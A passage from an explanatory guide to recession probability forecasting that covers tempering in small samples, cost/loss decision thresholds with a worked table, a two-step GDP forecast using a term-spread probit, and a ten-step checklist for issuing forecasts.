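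McLatchie and colleagues warn against skipping this step in small samples. In their example, every observation of a yes/no outcome so far happens to be the same, so the best-fitting forecast gives the other outcome zero probability. A forecaster who estimated the base rate only on the expansion of 1991 to 2001 would have made this mistake and given the next recession a probability of zero. They also note that tempering cannot repair a misspecified model's probabilities. The formula above covers only uncertainty about the coefficients, which is another reason to average over models.

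### Whether a better forecast changes a decision

Many users of a recession forecast must decide whether to protect themselves, for example by arranging a credit line or postponing an investment. Suppose protection costs C whether or not a recession comes, and avoids a loss L if one does. If the probability of recession is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so protection is worthwhile when p exceeds C/L. If a credit line costs $2 million and would avoid a $10 million loss, the threshold is 20 per cent.

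Weather forecasters have long used this rule, and *Predictability and economic value*, a guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, uses it to show how to turn probabilities into yes/no decisions. Granger and Pesaran argue in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* that economists should also tie forecast evaluation more closely to decisions.

The value of a forecast varies greatly between users. Suppose a detector gives alarms in 29 of the 36 recession months from 1990 to 2024 and in 38 of the 384 expansion months, and that an unprotected recession month costs 10 units. The best fixed policy is the cheaper of always protecting and never protecting.

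| Cost/loss ratio | Total cost, following the detector | Total cost, best fixed policy | Total cost, perfect forecast | Share of possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 | 210 | 18 | 55% |
| 0.086 (the base rate) | 127 | 360 | 31 | 71% |
| 0.20 | 204 | 360 | 72 | 54% |
| 0.50 | 405 | 360 | 180 | −25% |

The Australian weather-research body CAWCR explains that a forecast's value peaks when the cost/loss ratio equals the base rate. A user whose protection costs half the loss would do better to ignore this detector. A probability forecast is more useful because each user can apply their own threshold. CAWCR also warns that a threshold chosen from past performance may give less value in future, so it is better to derive the threshold from costs than from nine recessions. The rule also suits recessions less well than rain, because a firm cannot usually start and stop protecting itself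 every month.

A gain in log-likelihood therefore matters to a user only if it moves the forecast across that user's threshold. Suppose a richer model lowers the forecast from 6 to 3 per cent in all 384 expansion months. It gains 12 nats but changes nothing for someone with a threshold of 20 per cent. Another model raises the forecast from 15 to 25 per cent in the eight months of one recession. It gains only 4 nats, but the same user now acts in time. Similarly, McDonald, Thamotheram and colleagues (2016) found, for inflation in Britain and New Zealand, that the difference between forecasts was economically negligible for some cost/loss ratios.

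### A simple recession forecast inside a GDP forecast

One test of a recession probability is whether it improves a forecast of something else. Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2025), in *State-Dependent Forecasting of Economic Activity*, forecast US GDP growth in two steps. They first estimate the chance of recession h quarters ahead with a probit, then add that probability to a regression of future growth on current growth. For the probit, they tried the term spread alone, the term spread with a credit spread, and both spreads with the federal funds rate. The extra predictors added little, especially beyond two quarters, so their main results use the term spread alone.

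This simplest version of the two-step method predicted growth four quarters ahead more accurately than all the benchmarks from late 1981 to 2015. The table shows its mean squared error divided by each benchmark's, so a ratio below 1 means the two-step method was more accurate.

| Benchmark | All quarters | Recession quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Current growth only | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Current growth and the spread itself | 0.88 | 0.98 |
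| Growth that switches between two states | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The second row shows the value of turning the spread into a probability. When the curve is steep, the probability is close to zero and changes in the spread barely affect the growth forecast, whereas in a linear model they always have the same effect. But the advantage nearly disappears in recessions, which cover only 16 quarters. Kotchoni and Stevanovic advise taking those p-values "with a grain of salt".

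The results also depend on which GDP figures count as the outcome. The two-step method beat the model that uses only current growth at horizons of three to seven quarters when forecasts were compared with final, revised GDP, but it did worse at every horizon when they were compared with the first published figures. The tests stop before the pandemic and the long inversion that began in 2022, which would have wrongly lowered the growth forecast.

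Their treatment of late recession dates is worth copying. They fit the models only on data up to the latest turning point the NBER has announced, and update the coefficients only when it announces another. They also publish separate growth forecasts for a recession and an expansion. Actual growth in late 2008 and early 2009 was closer to the recession forecast than to the average one. Users can estimate L, the loss to avoid, directly from such a recession forecast.

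### A checklist for issuing the forecast

1. Choose one target and one horizon. The choice has gone wrong if the average forecast is being compared with the wrong base rate, such as 12 per cent for a recession at any time in the next year.
2. Fit the spread-only benchmark, using outcomes only up to the last announced turning point. If it scores worse than a constant forecast on later cycles, as it did three months ahead in Choi and colleagues' test, it is the wrong benchmark for that horizon.
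3. List the extra predictors with their expected signs. A coefficient that has the wrong sign, or changes sign when one recession is left out, is a reason to drop the predictor.
4. Fit the richer model with a penalty on the extra coefficients and none on the spread. Coefficients that keep growing as the penalty shrinks, or fitted probabilities within a thousandth of 0 or 1, are signs of separation.
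5. Compare the average fitted probability with the share of recession months. A large gap usually means that the software gave recession months extra weight, and the intercept needs correcting.
6. Compare the two models one business cycle at a time. If the richer model's lead disappears without one recession, treat it as evidence from one recession.
7. Set the weights, starting from equal ones and dividing any lead by the design effect. A weight above 0.9 after three or four recessions usually means that the calculation counted months as independent.
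8. Include coefficient uncertainty in each probability before averaging. A forecast near 0 or 100 per cent in conditions that the fitting data do not contain shows that the variance is too small.
9. Compare the result with the users' thresholds. If both models lead every user to the same decision, more work on the model is unlikely to be worth the cost. If the decision changes every month, the user needs a rule for how long to wait before acting.
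10. Publish the probability, keep a dated record of it, and score it when the outcome is known. If the model tends to change just after a forecast looked implausible, the forecaster is searching again, and the old version should keep running beside the new one.
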